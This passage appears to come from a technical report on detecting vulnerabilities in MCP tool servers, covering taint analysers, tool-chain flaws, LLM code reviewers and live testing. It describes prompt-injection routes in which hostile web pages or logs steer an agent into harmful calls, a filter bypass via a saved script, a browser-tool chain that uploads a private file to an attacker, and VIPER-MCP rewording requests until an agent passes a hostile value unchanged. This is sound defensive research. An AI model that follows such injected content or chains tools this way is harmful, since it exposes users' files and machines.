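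The evidence suggests that banning a few functions would prevent many of these flaws. In a separate survey of public servers, Hou and colleagues confirmed 118 vulnerable paths, and 97 of them ended in a call to `exec`, `execSync` or `execAsync`. `execAsync` isn't part of Node.js. Developers usually create it themselves as a wrapper around `exec` and could give it any name, so a rule that flags calls to `exec` would miss it. A rule against importing `exec` and `execSync` catches the wrapper too.

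Maintainers can't ban opening files or fetching web pages outright, because many handlers have to do one or the other. They can instead write one function that resolves and checks a path, as `read_note` does, and forbid direct calls to `open` everywhere else. The scanner then enforces the use of that function, and people only have to review that one function. This doesn't help with argument injection, where the dangerous call is often the recommended form, which passes the arguments as a list.

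The check should also fail when the scanner can't read a file. In the C and C++ study, 79% of the Semgrep results came with warnings about code it couldn't parse or rules that timed out, but every run reported success. A build system that looks only for findings would have passed those files as clean.

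## Tracing untrusted input through the code

The syntax-tree rule gave the wrong result for `sync_notes` and `find_text` because it checked each call in isolation. Taint analysis follows values through the code and reports a sink only if untrusted input can reach it.

### How taint spreads

A taint analyser needs a list of sources and a list of sinks. It treats every value from a source as tainted and works out, without running the program, what else in the code that value can influence. When a tainted value reaches a sink without passing through an effective guard, the analyser reports the path.

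In May 2026, Hou and colleagues published MCP-BiFlow, a taint analyser for MCP servers. Its rules for spreading taint are simple enough to apply by hand. Here T(x) means that x is tainted, and the arrow means "therefore":

```
Assignment   x = y               T(y)      →  T(x)
Field        o.f = v             T(v)      →  T(o.f)
             x = o.f             T(o.f)    →  T(x)
Call         g(a)                T(a)      →  T(p)   (p: g's parameter)
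Return       x = g(...)          T(result) →  T(x)   (result: what g returns)
Assembly     r = {..., v, ...}   T(v)      →  T(r)
Sink         K(v)                T(v)      →  report the path
```

Joining strings also passes on taint. In `count_lines`, the taint spreads from `note` to `"wc -l " + note` and then to `command`, which reaches the shell. `sync_notes` produces no report, because its command comes from the settings, which aren't on the list of sources. If the agent can edit the settings, they belong on the list.

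In `find_text`, the call rule carries the taint into the parameter of `run_shell`. To trace it further, the analyser needs the code of `run_shell` or a description of what the function does with its arguments. Analysers come with descriptions for many popular libraries, but not for a company's own package of shared utilities.

The method tracks which values an outsider might influence, but not what those values will be, and it usually assumes that either branch of an `if` can run. It can therefore report a path that no real call would take.

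### The `fetch_html` tool, line by line

The server fetch-mcp lets an agent download web pages. According to OSV's *GHSA-8fxj-2g9q-8fjw* (2025), versions up to 1.0.2 have an SSRF flaw, CVE-2025-65513, that gets around the server's check for private addresses. This is a shortened version of the code behind the `fetch_html` tool:

```ts
 1  // index.ts
 2  server.setRequestHandler(CallToolRequestSchema, async (request) => {
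 3    const args = RequestPayloadSchema.parse(request.params.arguments);
 4    if (request.params.name === "fetch_html")
 5      return Fetcher.html(args);
 6  });
 7
 8  // Fetcher.ts
 9  static async html(payload) {
10    const response = await this._fetch(payload);
11    let html = await response.text();
12    html = this.applyLengthLimits(html);
13    return { content: [{ type: "text", text: html }] };
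14  }
15  static async _fetch({ url, headers }) {
16    if (is_ip_private(url)) throw new Error("Private address");
17    return await fetch(url, { headers });
18  }
```

The source is `request.params.arguments` on line 3, which holds whatever the caller sent.

| Line | What the code does | Rule | Tainted as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Checks the arguments against the schema and stores them | Call, return, assignment | `args`, including `args.url` |
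| 5 | Passes them to `Fetcher.html` | Call | `payload` |
| 10 | Passes them on to `_fetch` | Call | The parameter of `_fetch` |
| 15 | Unpacks the parameter | Field | `url` and `headers` |
| 16 | Tests for a private address | Guard | No change |
| 17 | Contacts the address | Sink | Report |

The schema check on line 3 constrains only the form of the address, so the address stays tainted. Line 4 reads the tool's name, which determines where the call goes but never becomes part of the address. On line 17, both `url` and `headers` are tainted. MCP-BiFlow specifies which arguments matter for each sink, and for SSRF it is the address.

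Line 16 is the hard part because the analyser has to determine whether the guard works. This guard fails because the code passes the complete URL to `is_ip_private`, which expects a host name or a numeric address such as `192.168.1.1`. The test therefore always returns false, as the *CVE Vulnerability Report* on the flaw explains. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package* (2025) recommends upgrading to version 1.1.0 or, as a workaround, passing only the host name.

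MCP-BiFlow's rules record the check but still treat the input as tainted. Keeping the taint would be right even for the corrected call, because a harmless-looking host name can lead to a private address. An analyser that cleared the taint based on the function's name would have dropped the report.

Untrusted text also flows in the other direction, from a web page to the model. On line 11, `response.text()` returns the text of a stranger's page. Line 12 shortens it, and line 13 puts it into the tool's result, which the model will read. MCP-BiFlow labels this kind of taint separately and traces it backwards from the result to the content's source.

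Every working page reader has such a path and the developer can't fix it, so it isn't a mistake in the same sense. But it does show which tools bring outside text to the model. In the Kubernetes case, a path like this carried the hostile log message that led to the second, harmful call.

### Why general analysers find so little

CodeQL, GitHub's code analyser, can follow values through many functions and files. But when Hou and colleagues tested it with its default queries, it found only one of 32 disclosed MCP flaws, because it had no suitable source of untrusted input to start from.

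Nothing in fetch-mcp's own code calls the function that begins on line 2. The server passes it to the MCP kit, which runs it when a message arrives. An analyser without a description of MCP finds no outside input reaching the function's `request` parameter, so it doesn't mark the parameter as tainted. The `fetch` call on line 17 is on its list of sinks, but it finds no tainted value reaching that call.

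Web applications have the same structure. In Flask, a Python framework for websites, the developer writes a function and attaches it to a web address, and Flask calls the function. Analysers deal with this by including descriptions of Flask, FastAPI and other popular frameworks. GitHub keeps adding more. In August 2026, for example, GitHub (2026) announced that CodeQL would treat the declared inputs of one kind of controller in Sails, a JavaScript framework, as coming from outside.

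Rules for Semgrep can be just as specific. One rule bundled with the mcp-server-semgrep package follows taint to calls that start a program, but its only source is `event`, the object through which Amazon's Lambda service passes input to a function. The rule would work on `count_lines` if someone changed its taint source.

A missing source is hard to notice because the analyser reports nothing, just as it would for a safe server. Semgrep, a simpler scanner, found eight of the 32 flaws, probably because some of its rules look only for a dangerous call and so don't need a source.

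### Recovering the tools from the code

Adding one source for MCP wouldn't be enough, because developers declare tools in many ways. Hou and colleagues read 100 Python servers and 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript and sorted them by style:

| How the server declares its tools | Python | JavaScript or TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with a line such as `@mcp.tool()` above the handler | 54 | 30 |
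| By calling a registration function | 1 | 14 |
| Through general handlers for protocol messages | 13 | 44 |
| In another way, or in several | 32 | 12 |

In the direct style, a tool's name and its handler appear together. fetch-mcp instead uses general protocol handlers, so one function lists the tools and another, shown above, receives every call and passes it on. An analyser that supports only the direct style would cover about half of the Python servers and less than a third of the others.

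MCP-BiFlow first looks for places where a server publishes a tool. It recognises ten ways of publishing one and records each tool's name and likely handler. It follows imports and wrapper functions, and if the tool is an object, it looks for the handler in fields with names like `execute` or `callback`.

Next it looks for the code that routes calls, of which it recognises 16 variants. A Python server might use any of these:

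```python
if name == "count_lines":                      # a chain of tests
    return count_lines(arguments["note"])

return HANDLERS[name](arguments)               # a lookup table

return getattr(self, f"handle_{name}")(arguments)   # a constructed name
```

The last form is the hardest to analyse because the handler's name never appears in the line that calls it. The analyser has to construct the name `handle_count_lines` itself, using the tool names in the published list.

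Finally, MCP-BiFlow matches each published tool with the branch and handler that serve it, and analyses that route separately. Otherwise, an argument meant for a weather tool would seem to reach the shell call of every other tool in the same function, causing many false alarms. If MCP-BiFlow can't find the routing code, it uses the handler from the published definition.

Hou and colleagues tested how much the recovery of handlers contributed. Their complete system produced 859 individual findings, of which human reviewers confirmed 424. Without the recovery step, it produced only 287 of those 424. The step therefore accounts for about a third of the confirmed findings, though the test can't measure how many flaws the complete system missed.

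### Sources and sinks on both sides

MCP-BiFlow then assigns sources and sinks to each tool. If the server declares tools directly, the handler's parameters are the sources. In a general handler like fetch-mcp's, only the arguments in that tool's branch are sources, and the tool's name is not.

It is sometimes unclear whether the caller still controls a value. For example, a handler may accept any text but then replace everything except "news" and "weather" with a fixed default. MCP-BiFlow has a language model, GPT-5.3-Codex, read the relevant lines and decide. The model is told to drop values that the code has reduced to a constant or a closed list, and to keep other request values. When Hou and colleagues removed this step, the number of real findings fell from 424 to 324.

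The harmful sinks include calls that run commands or code, open files, contact other machines or query databases. In the return direction, the sources include downloaded pages, file contents, the output of other programs, Git histories and pod logs, and the sink is the tool's result. MCP-BiFlow flags a tool's result only if the result depends on such content, so it does not flag a tool that returns "File saved".

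To build a path, the system works from both ends. It computes everything that the request arguments can influence and everything that can influence a given sink, then keeps the overlap:

```
candidates = reachable_from(arguments) ∩ can_reach(sink)
```

It discards a candidate if the path contains a guard it accepts as effective. Examples are a strict allowlist, a parameterised query, an address with a fixed host, and a check that the resolved file path is inside the allowed directory. `read_note` would pass because of this last check. It sends any other guard to the language model.

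### What each tool found in 32 known flaws

In the test on the 32 disclosed flaws, Hou and colleagues gave a tool credit only if its report matched the known flaw.

| Tool | Flaws found | Recall | Support for MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 | 94% | Many styles of declaration and routing |
| MCPScan | 11 | 34% | MCP-specific rules, with a language model to sort the results |
| Snyk Code | 10 | 31% | Entry points in the main kits |
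| Semgrep | 8 | 25% | None specific to MCP |
| CodeQL, default queries | 1 | 3% | None specific to MCP |

All 32 cases are vulnerable, so the test measures recall but not precision. A program that flagged every line of code would also have found them all. The same team built MCP-BiFlow and chose the cases, so the tool's recall on unfamiliar servers may well be lower than 94%.

In the detailed results, coverage depended on more than MCP support. All 11 of MCPScan's hits were among the 19 command and code flaws, and the researchers considered several of the file cases outside its scope. All ten of Snyk Code's hits were in JavaScript or TypeScript servers. It found none of the nine flaws in Python servers, although it officially recognises the main Python kits. Hou and colleagues attribute its misses to wrappers, unusual routing and paths that run through returned content.

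It isn't entirely clear which two flaws MCP-BiFlow missed. The paper's text and results table both list CVE-2025-61685, in the agent framework Mastra, as missed. In the text, the other is CVE-2025-65513, the `fetch_html` flaw that the paper uses to explain its method. The table lists that flaw as found and CVE-2026-2178, in a server for Apple's Xcode, as missed. The total is 30 either way.

CodeQL's single hit is weak evidence about its engine, which can clearly follow values from handler parameters once it has a description of MCP. Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP on the same engine, with 1,232 lines of their own queries that treat those parameters as sources. The full system, which also runs each server to confirm the flaw, succeeded on 120 of 130 vulnerable servers. VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers, which inflates the success rate, but even if all ten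 failures were among the other 63, it succeeded on 53 of them. Its second stage works from paths that CodeQL supplies, so these successes depended on the engine following the values.

### Support in established scanners

Snyk was early to add MCP sources to its scanner. According to *Snyk Code* (Roth, 2025), the scanner would recognise them from 23 July 2025 in the official Python and TypeScript kits, FastMCP, and Spring AI for Java. The benchmark shows that support for the main kits helps but leaves many servers uncovered.

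GitHub's recent work on CodeQL has focused on code other than tool servers. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) describes a query that finds user-supplied text flowing into a model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The query protects applications that call a model, whereas a tool server receives calls from one. The release notes for the next version, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1* (2026), list new sources for Angular, a web framework, but none for MCP. CodeQL already had many checks by then, running 497 security queries by default that covered 170 CWE types.

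Developers can add the missing sources themselves. CodeQL accepts custom descriptions, and since August 2026 these can treat what a specific file exports as a source or sink. A project that keeps all its handlers in one file could use this to mark their parameters. Semgrep users can write a taint rule whose source is any parameter of a function decorated with `@mcp.tool()`. Either takes much less work than MCP-BiFlow because a team needs to cover only the style its own server uses.

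The free version of Semgrep also can't track taint between files. Trail of Bits therefore instructs its auditors to check for the paid version, Semgrep Pro, before every scan, and says it produces about 250% more real findings. In `fetch_html`, `index.ts` receives the arguments and `Fetcher.ts` sends the request, so the free version would fail to connect the two even with a perfect MCP rule.

Scanners based on language models may not need such descriptions, since a model can often identify from the code which functions handle tool calls. GitHub now offers one alongside CodeQL, and in October 2026 extended it from proposed changes to entire repositories, partly to find problems that rules miss in languages CodeQL already covers (*AI Scan for repositories in public preview*, 2026).

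GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) states that the scan's findings are advisory and can't block a change from being merged. The scan also skips changes proposed from forks, which are separate copies of a repository. Outside contributors to open-source projects normally work in forks, so the scan would miss many of the changes to public tool servers that most need checking.

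### From 549 candidates to 118 confirmed paths

Hou and colleagues also ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 public repositories, just over half of them in Python and the rest in TypeScript or JavaScript. After merging near-duplicates, they had 549 groups of findings in 424 servers.

In a first review, people judged 278 of the groups worth reporting and 55 uncertain, and rejected 216. They gave three main reasons for the rejections:

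- In 122 cases, the caller's input didn't control where a request went. A search term in the address of a fixed site is tainted, for instance, but it can't change which machine the server contacts.
- In 53 cases, the target was fixed or came only from the configuration.
- In 21 cases, an earlier check made it impossible to exploit the shell command.

A second, stricter review decided which findings to disclose to the developers. It confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers and rejected the rest. Experts confirmed these paths by reviewing the code, not by reproducing attacks. Hou and colleagues warn against treating 118 out of 549 as the tool's precision, because they set the tool to report generously and then disclosed conservatively.

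Of the confirmed paths, 111 let an attacker run commands or code, five affect database queries and two are SSRF flaws. None involves file access, although ten of the 32 known flaws do. Path traversal can't be that rare, since Sun and colleagues found new cases in public servers, including PromptX, which has 3,700 stars on GitHub. The review concentrated on the findings the system ranked as most dangerous, so file-access flaws may have ranked too low to be reviewed.

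In one confirmed path, the untrusted input came from downloaded data, not from the tool's arguments. The server search-solodit-mcp looks up reports on Solodit, a public collection of security findings. The caller supplies a report's short name, and the handler downloads the data and passes part of it to `eval`. The caller can only choose the report, so any injected code would have to come from the downloaded data. An analyser that treated only the caller's arguments as untrusted could miss this flaw.

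### Where the trail breaks

Ordinary JavaScript can defeat the propagation rules. A handler that reads several files might contain this line:

```js
paths.forEach(path => readFile(path));
```

If `paths` is tainted, each `path` should be too. But the code passes the small inner function to `forEach` instead of calling it directly, so the analyser can't apply its call rule unless it has a description of `forEach`. This is a smaller version of the problem with unrecognised handlers. According to Hou and colleagues, MCP-BiFlow missed the Mastra flaw because it couldn't carry taint into an inner function of this kind. They also mention trouble with parameters that the code unpacks from an object and gives default values.

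Servers that create their handlers while running are even harder to analyse. Some read a description of a web service at startup and make a tool for each of its functions. The tools' names appear nowhere in the source code, so a scanner can't find them there, however many routing styles it recognises. Running the server and requesting its tool list would give the names, but static analysis doesn't run the code.

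Judging a guard is the hardest part, because the analyser has to determine what it achieves as well as whether it exists. Analysers mostly use rules of thumb. In February 2026, for example, GitHub's *CodeQL adds Go 1.26 and Kotlin 2.3.10 support and improves query accuracy* (2026) announced that CodeQL would accept more kinds of regular-expression check as protection against SSRF and path traversal in Java and Kotlin. This removes false alarms about strict patterns, but it could also silence correct warnings about loose ones, such as a pattern that only requires an address to start with `https://`.

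Even a careful reader can misjudge whether a check blocks unsafe input. The server auth-fetch-mcp had a function to reject private IPv6 addresses. According to GitLab, the function missed one notation for the machine's own address, because Node.js rewrites `::ffff:127.0.0.1` as `::ffff:7f00:1` before the function runs (CVE-2026-49857). To find this flaw, an analyser would have to reproduce how Node.js rewrites the address.

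The language model in MCP-BiFlow helps modestly with guards. Without it, 66 findings that the complete system rejected would have stayed unresolved, and there would still have been 424 real findings. So the model saved the reviewers some work without discarding any flaw they had confirmed, though it may have discarded real flaws that nobody rechecked.

A path may also depend on a condition that isn't a guard at all. The server mcp-server-text-editor lets an agent view and edit files. When the agent asks to view a folder, the handler lists the contents with a shell command, roughly like this:

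```js
const stats = await fs.stat(filePath);
if (stats.isDirectory())
  execSync(`find "${filePath}" -type f | sort`);
```

The handler checks only that `filePath` is an absolute path. The taint rules trace `filePath` directly to the shell, and Hou and colleagues confirmed the flaw as a command injection. But the command runs only if `filePath` exactly matches an existing folder, so an attacker who wants the shell to run `$(date)` first needs a folder with `$(date)` in its name. A downloaded repository could contain one, or an earlier tool call could create it.

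## Finding flaws that arise when tools are combined

If another tool on the text-editor server can create the oddly named folder, that tool and the viewing tool are dangerous together. A scanner that examines each tool separately could reasonably pass the folder tool as harmless and the viewing tool as too hard to exploit. A sequence in which one call prepares something that a later call uses is called a tool chain.

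### A word filter and a second tool

Suppose a server has these two handlers:

```python
FORBIDDEN = {"rm", "shutdown"}

def execute_command(command):
    if FORBIDDEN & set(command.split()):
        raise ValueError("Forbidden command")
    return subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True, text=True)

def write_file(path, text):
    Path(path).write_text(text)
```

Zha and colleagues found two tools in a real server that an attacker can combine to bypass a filter. `execute_command` runs shell commands but rejects any that contain the word `rm`, which deletes files. `write_file` only saves text. An attacker can use `write_file` to save a script that contains `rm`, then use `execute_command` to run it. The filter allows this because it checks only the command, which contains the script's name but not its contents. The researchers reproduced the bypass in an isolated copy of the server.

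Many analysers rely on a call graph, a map of which functions call which. This server's call graph doesn't connect the two handlers because neither calls the other. The model calls one after the other at run time, and the only link between them is a file on the disk. A taint analyser might still report the shell call in `execute_command`, but a reviewer could dismiss the report because the tool is meant to run commands and has a filter.

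### How SCAN-MCP looks for chains

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to find such chains. It uses a language model to propose links between tools and then checks some of those links with ordinary code.

SCAN-MCP first matches each tool's name to its handler. The model suggests a handler, and SCAN-MCP accepts it only if the function exists at the stated place in the server's own code and the surrounding code connects it to the tool. SCAN-MCP then extracts a slice of the program containing the handler and the local functions it calls. It records each call to an installed library but doesn't open the library.

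The model uses each slice to write a short description of the tool and list its sources and sinks by type, such as "file write" or "command execution". At this stage, it also suggests possible flaws within single tools.

To find chains, the system uses the model to check, for every ordered pair of tools on the server, whether the first tool's output or side effect could feed the second, for example through a file or a database record, and whether the first tool could create a condition that the second needs. If either is possible, the system adds an arrow from the first tool to the second in a graph of the tools. For the server above, the graph would contain an arrow from `write_file` to `execute_command`.

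Ordinary code then searches the graph for paths. It keeps a path only if

- the first tool has a source of untrusted input,
- the last tool has a dangerous sink,
- no tool appears twice,
- at least one arrow stands for data passing between tools, and
- the path has at most four tools.

The limit on length keeps the search manageable. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, but most servers have fewer than ten tools. Checking all 462 ordered pairs on one server with 22 tools cost about 19 cents.

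The model turns each remaining candidate into a report by drafting a sequence of calls and predicting a visible effect, such as a new file. As with Semgrep's reports, Zha and colleagues had to reproduce the effect to confirm a report.

### The test on 100 servers

Zha and colleagues compared SCAN-MCP with other scanners on the same 100 servers they had used to test Semgrep, which had a precision of 19%. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, also uses a language model. For the "model alone" test, they gave Grok-4-fast, the model SCAN-MCP used for reasoning, the raw repositories without the slices, graph or checks.

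| Scanner | Single-tool reports confirmed | Tool-chain reports confirmed | Precision | Real single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 | 83% | |
| Model alone | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 | 51% | 44 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 of 191 | No reports | 37% | 43 |

SCAN-MCP confirmed the most flaws and had the fewest false alarms. It may have had some advantage in the confirmation step, because each of its reports came with calls to try and an effect to look for. As with Semgrep, some of its 26 unconfirmed reports may be real.

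SCAN-MCP misses many flaws, as the last column shows. Zha and colleagues don't report recall, since nobody knows how many flaws the 100 servers contain. But the model alone found 44 real single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP didn't, so there were at least 149, and SCAN-MCP found at most 70% of them.

To check whether the earlier calls in each chain mattered, the researchers repeated the 19 confirmed attacks with only the last tool, starting from the same clean state. They also tried repeated and encoded inputs. None of the 19 effects appeared. This is good evidence that the earlier calls contributed, but it doesn't prove they were necessary, since a more persistent attacker might succeed with the last tool alone. The 19 chains also came from only nine servers, so they are weak evidence of how common chains are.

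### What the checks discard

When Zha and colleagues removed the evidence requirements and pattern filters, SCAN-MCP produced 519 reports instead of 150. They confirmed 168 flaws instead of 124, including eight more tool chains, but precision fell from 83% to 32%. A reviewer would have to check 369 extra reports to find 44 more flaws, or about eight reports per flaw.

Reviewing the reports is probably too much work for a marketplace that screens thousands of servers, but it seems worthwhile for the maintainer of a single server, because 519 reports on 100 servers average only about five per server.

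Slicing mattered even more. Without it, the researchers confirmed only 46 of 215 reports and no chains, a worse result than the model achieved alone.

SCAN-MCP prompts the model to cite the code behind each source and sink, but no program fully verifies the citations. Of 2,792 citations, 2,618 matched the code exactly or after minor clean-up. The researchers examined 38 that weren't literal copies and found three that pointed to unrelated handlers.

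### Chains in complete agent applications

Chains made up only 15% of SCAN-MCP's confirmed flaws. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications. Of the 365 flaws it confirmed by running the agents, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool.

One likely reason is that these applications had about 50 tools each, while the servers in the other sample had between seven and eight. The studies also count flaws differently. Wu and colleagues identified 199 tools whose inputs could reach a dangerous call, so many of the 365 flaws must share a final tool, and one repair might remove several. Their test for command injection was also fairly lenient, because it only required the attacker's text to reach the call's arguments.

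In their main example, a user asks the agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a script and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page supply a program that runs on the user's machine.

The hostile text came from outside content of this kind in 140 of the 365 cases and from the user in the rest. For SSRF, outside content was the more common source (53 of 97 cases), probably because agents often take web addresses from the pages they read.

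A developer who knows the whole chain can choose where to break it. Wu and colleagues suggest doing so either where untrusted content first enters or at the parameter of the final dangerous call. The final call is usually the better place, because a tool added later might let untrusted content in by another route.

### Who should fix a combined flaw

SCAN-MCP also found a chain of tool calls in a widely used server that controls a browser. The agent opens an attacker's page with `browser_navigate`, clicks the page's upload button with `browser_click`, and then calls `browser_file_upload` with the path of a private file. In the researchers' test, the file reached the attacker's site. The vendor first ruled the report out of scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the server handled upload paths, which fixed the flaw.

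Zha and colleagues don't name the server, but the tools have the same names as those in Microsoft's Playwright server. Playwright's *File Upload* explains how these tools depend on each other. When a click opens a page's file chooser, only the upload tool can run until the agent selects a file or cancels. The upload tool is designed to respond to that chooser, so the click has to come before the upload in the attack.

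If this was the server, the fix was probably version 0.0.55. That version limits uploads to the user's workspace folders by default, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*. The limit also covers other ways of giving files to a page, which matters because the server's `browser_drop` tool can deliver a file without a file chooser. A hostile page might still obtain a password file that the user keeps in the workspace. Playwright's *Configuration* calls the limit "not a security boundary" and tells users to rely on client permissions for real isolation.

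Security policies usually cover one component at a time, so they can easily leave out flaws that arise when tools are combined. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers a server for a store of passwords and keys, excludes vulnerabilities inherent in the underlying AI model. Model Context Protocol's policy covers the specification and the official kits, so it does not cover combined flaws in other people's servers. Syed's draft for the IETF describes the resulting gap, in which the host trusts the server to limit what its tools can do, the server trusts the host to have vetted the arguments, and both are often wrong. The NSA concludes that nobody can patch such risks at a single interface or endpoint.

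That conclusion is too pessimistic for the browser case, where changing one tool broke the attack chain. The server's maintainers controlled all three tools and could see how they worked together. Maintainers should therefore accept responsibility for attack chains within their own server, even if exploiting them also requires a hijacked model.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the tools come from different servers. A user who connects one server that writes files and another that runs commands gets the same dangerous pair as in the first example, although neither developer saw the other's code. SCAN-MCP doesn't check for these chains. Only the host has the full list of tools, so whoever operates it has to decide which ones an agent may use together.

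### Language models without the scaffolding

The "model alone" result is weak evidence of how well the best code reviewers perform, because Grok-4-fast was far from the strongest model available in 2026. More capable models do much better, especially when they run as coding agents that can search a repository.

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well two such agents could find known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects. Codex ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, both without internet search. The table shows the Java results for three types of flaw that also occur in tool servers, with precision in brackets. IRIS, a specialised system that combines a language model with CodeQL, used the same model as Codex in this test.

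| Tool | Path traversal (49 flaws) | Command injection (11 flaws) | Code injection (17 flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 44 (37%) | 5 (42%) | 15 (39%) |
| Codex | 37 (59%) | 2 (40%) | 7 (64%) |
| IRIS | 23 (8%) | 1 (20%) | 4 (8%) |
| CodeQL | 16 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 6 (0.3%) | 1 (20%) | 0 |

The agents found far more path traversal flaws than the traditional scanners and raised fewer false alarms. They did worse on command injection, the most common type in tool servers, though 11 cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The models may have seen some of these published flaws in training, which would inflate their results.

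Li and colleagues therefore also ran the tools on current versions of active projects. In 15 Java projects, Codex gave 22 warnings, seven of them false, and Claude Code gave 77, 63 of them false. However, the researchers used Codex to decide which warnings were real, including its own. People checked 621 of its decisions across all the tools' warnings and agreed with 94%. The large gap between the two agents is therefore probably real, but Codex's exact score is somewhat doubtful.

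*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that general models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of safe functions, compared with 9.7% for the paper's own specialised model. But a single function often doesn't show whether its caller has already checked the input, so the test leaves out evidence that an agent could look up.

Scaffolding doesn't always help a strong model. IRIS found fewer flaws than Codex in all three columns of the table, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the rigid steps of such systems, which hold capable models back. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models review 265 real code changes that had each introduced a security flaw. OpenAI's security plug-in lowered the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often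 reported nothing. Anthropic's security harness raised the share for Claude Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points, at about ten times the cost.

SCAN-MCP's lead over the plain model might therefore shrink or disappear with a stronger model in both roles. Its slices and graph could still help with chains, which require the reviewer to connect distant pieces of code. Yang and colleagues found that the models caught about seven in ten flaws when the cause lay in one file, but fewer than four in ten when it was spread over five or more.

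Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *VulnGym* that agents struggle with long paths. They gave agents a published description of each flaw and asked them to locate where the attack enters the code and where it does harm. The best agent located seven of the 31 flaws with the longest paths. The agents used open-weight models rather than the strongest available. An answer also had to be within five lines of the right place, so the agents may have understood more flaws than the score suggests.

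Without any special harness, the models in Yang and colleagues' test found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were roughly tied at the top. Models are improving quickly. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. A review by Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes and cost about 44 cents on average, cheap enough to run on every change to a small server. However, all the code was in C, C++ or Rust, and the test didn't measure how many of the models' other warnings were false.

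In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. In one case, a change to the download program curl left a request pointing at memory that the program had already freed. Four models reported that the program never freed the memory. A developer who followed those reports would look for a missing clean-up step and leave the flaw in place.

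## Confirming a suspected flaw by running the server

A maintainer who receives a scanner's report must check whether the flaw exists and whether the explanation is right, and can often do both by running the server. If a tester can get a tool to do something harmless that it should never do, such as create a marker file outside its folder, the flaw is real and the test shows which value caused it.

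Running the server fails to confirm many reported flaws. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser analysed over 19,000 MCP server repositories for the security company Trend Micro and concluded that only 4.1% of the flaws an AI had identified were exploitable.

### From a path in the code to a working attack

`count_lines` passes its argument straight to a shell. An attacker who works through the model must still get it to choose that tool, which is harder on a server like bytebot, whose 16 tools overlap in purpose. The model must then copy the hostile value into the call exactly, but models tend to correct text that looks wrong. Finally, the value must get past any guards in the handler.

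A server's external requirements can also block a test. Zha and colleagues couldn't confirm some of SCAN-MCP's reports because the server needed a login or a storage service that they didn't have.

Only the guards stop someone who can send a `tools/call` message directly, without going through an agent. If tests with an agent never manage to exploit a path, it may therefore still be a serious flaw, especially on a server that accepts HTTP requests from strangers.

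### How VIPER-MCP leads an agent to the sink

VIPER-MCP, which Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, combines taint rules with a live test. It first uses CodeQL to find paths from tool arguments to dangerous calls. An ordinary CodeQL alert gives the file and line of the source and the sink but not the tool, so VIPER-MCP runs a second set of queries to find the smallest function around the source and match it to a tool. If several tools could be responsible, it tries each one.

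It then starts the server with a recorder attached to every sink in the alerts. In Python, a recorder for the shell call in `count_lines` could look like this:

```python
real_call = subprocess.check_output

def recorded_call(command, *args, **kwargs):
    seen.append(command)
    return real_call(command, *args, **kwargs)

subprocess.check_output = recorded_call
```

The handler works as before, but the tester now has the exact text that reached the shell, which is better evidence than the agent's account of what it did.

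Next, a language model writes four differently framed requests in ordinary language, each meant to make an agent call the suspect tool with a test value. Another model acts as the agent and receives the requests along with the server's tools. A judge model gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for choosing the right tool and one for how far the test value got towards the sink.

The best attempt becomes a starting point for later rounds. If the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the framing of the request. If the agent chose the right tool but the value didn't arrive intact, VIPER-MCP keeps the framing and changes the value. It continues until it observes the harmful effect or reaches its limit on rounds. The paper's two worked cases took five and eight rounds.

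VIPER-MCP counts an attempt as a success once the attacker's value reaches the sink, even if nothing harmful follows, for example because the test machine lacks a program the attack needs. For new discoveries, Sun and colleagues also required an observable effect. All 106 previously unknown flaws they found in 39,884 public repositories met this standard, and 67 had received CVE numbers by the time of the paper. The servers certainly contain more flaws, since VIPER-MCP covers only command injection, SSRF and path traversal, and can test only servers it manages to start.

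The test is slower than a code scan. On 500 randomly chosen servers, it averaged about 15 minutes per server, including less than a minute and a half of static analysis.

### Models that change the attacker's value

In one worked case, lanhu-mcp has a tool for project messages that takes a web address, extracts what should be a project number, and puts it into a file path without checking it. When VIPER-MCP's request replaced the number with a hostile path, the agent put an ordinary number back. The hostile path got through in the next round, inside an address that otherwise looked normal.

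In the other case, which involved a Git tool in the context-sync server, the agent escaped or removed the characters that would have broken out of the intended command. VIPER-MCP detected this by comparing the value it had requested with the message the server received. After several more rewordings, the agent passed the value on unchanged.

Some of this protection is probably accidental. A model that has seen many project numbers writes a number where one belongs, whether or not it detects an attack. For the same reason, the model may pass on a hostile value that looks normal.

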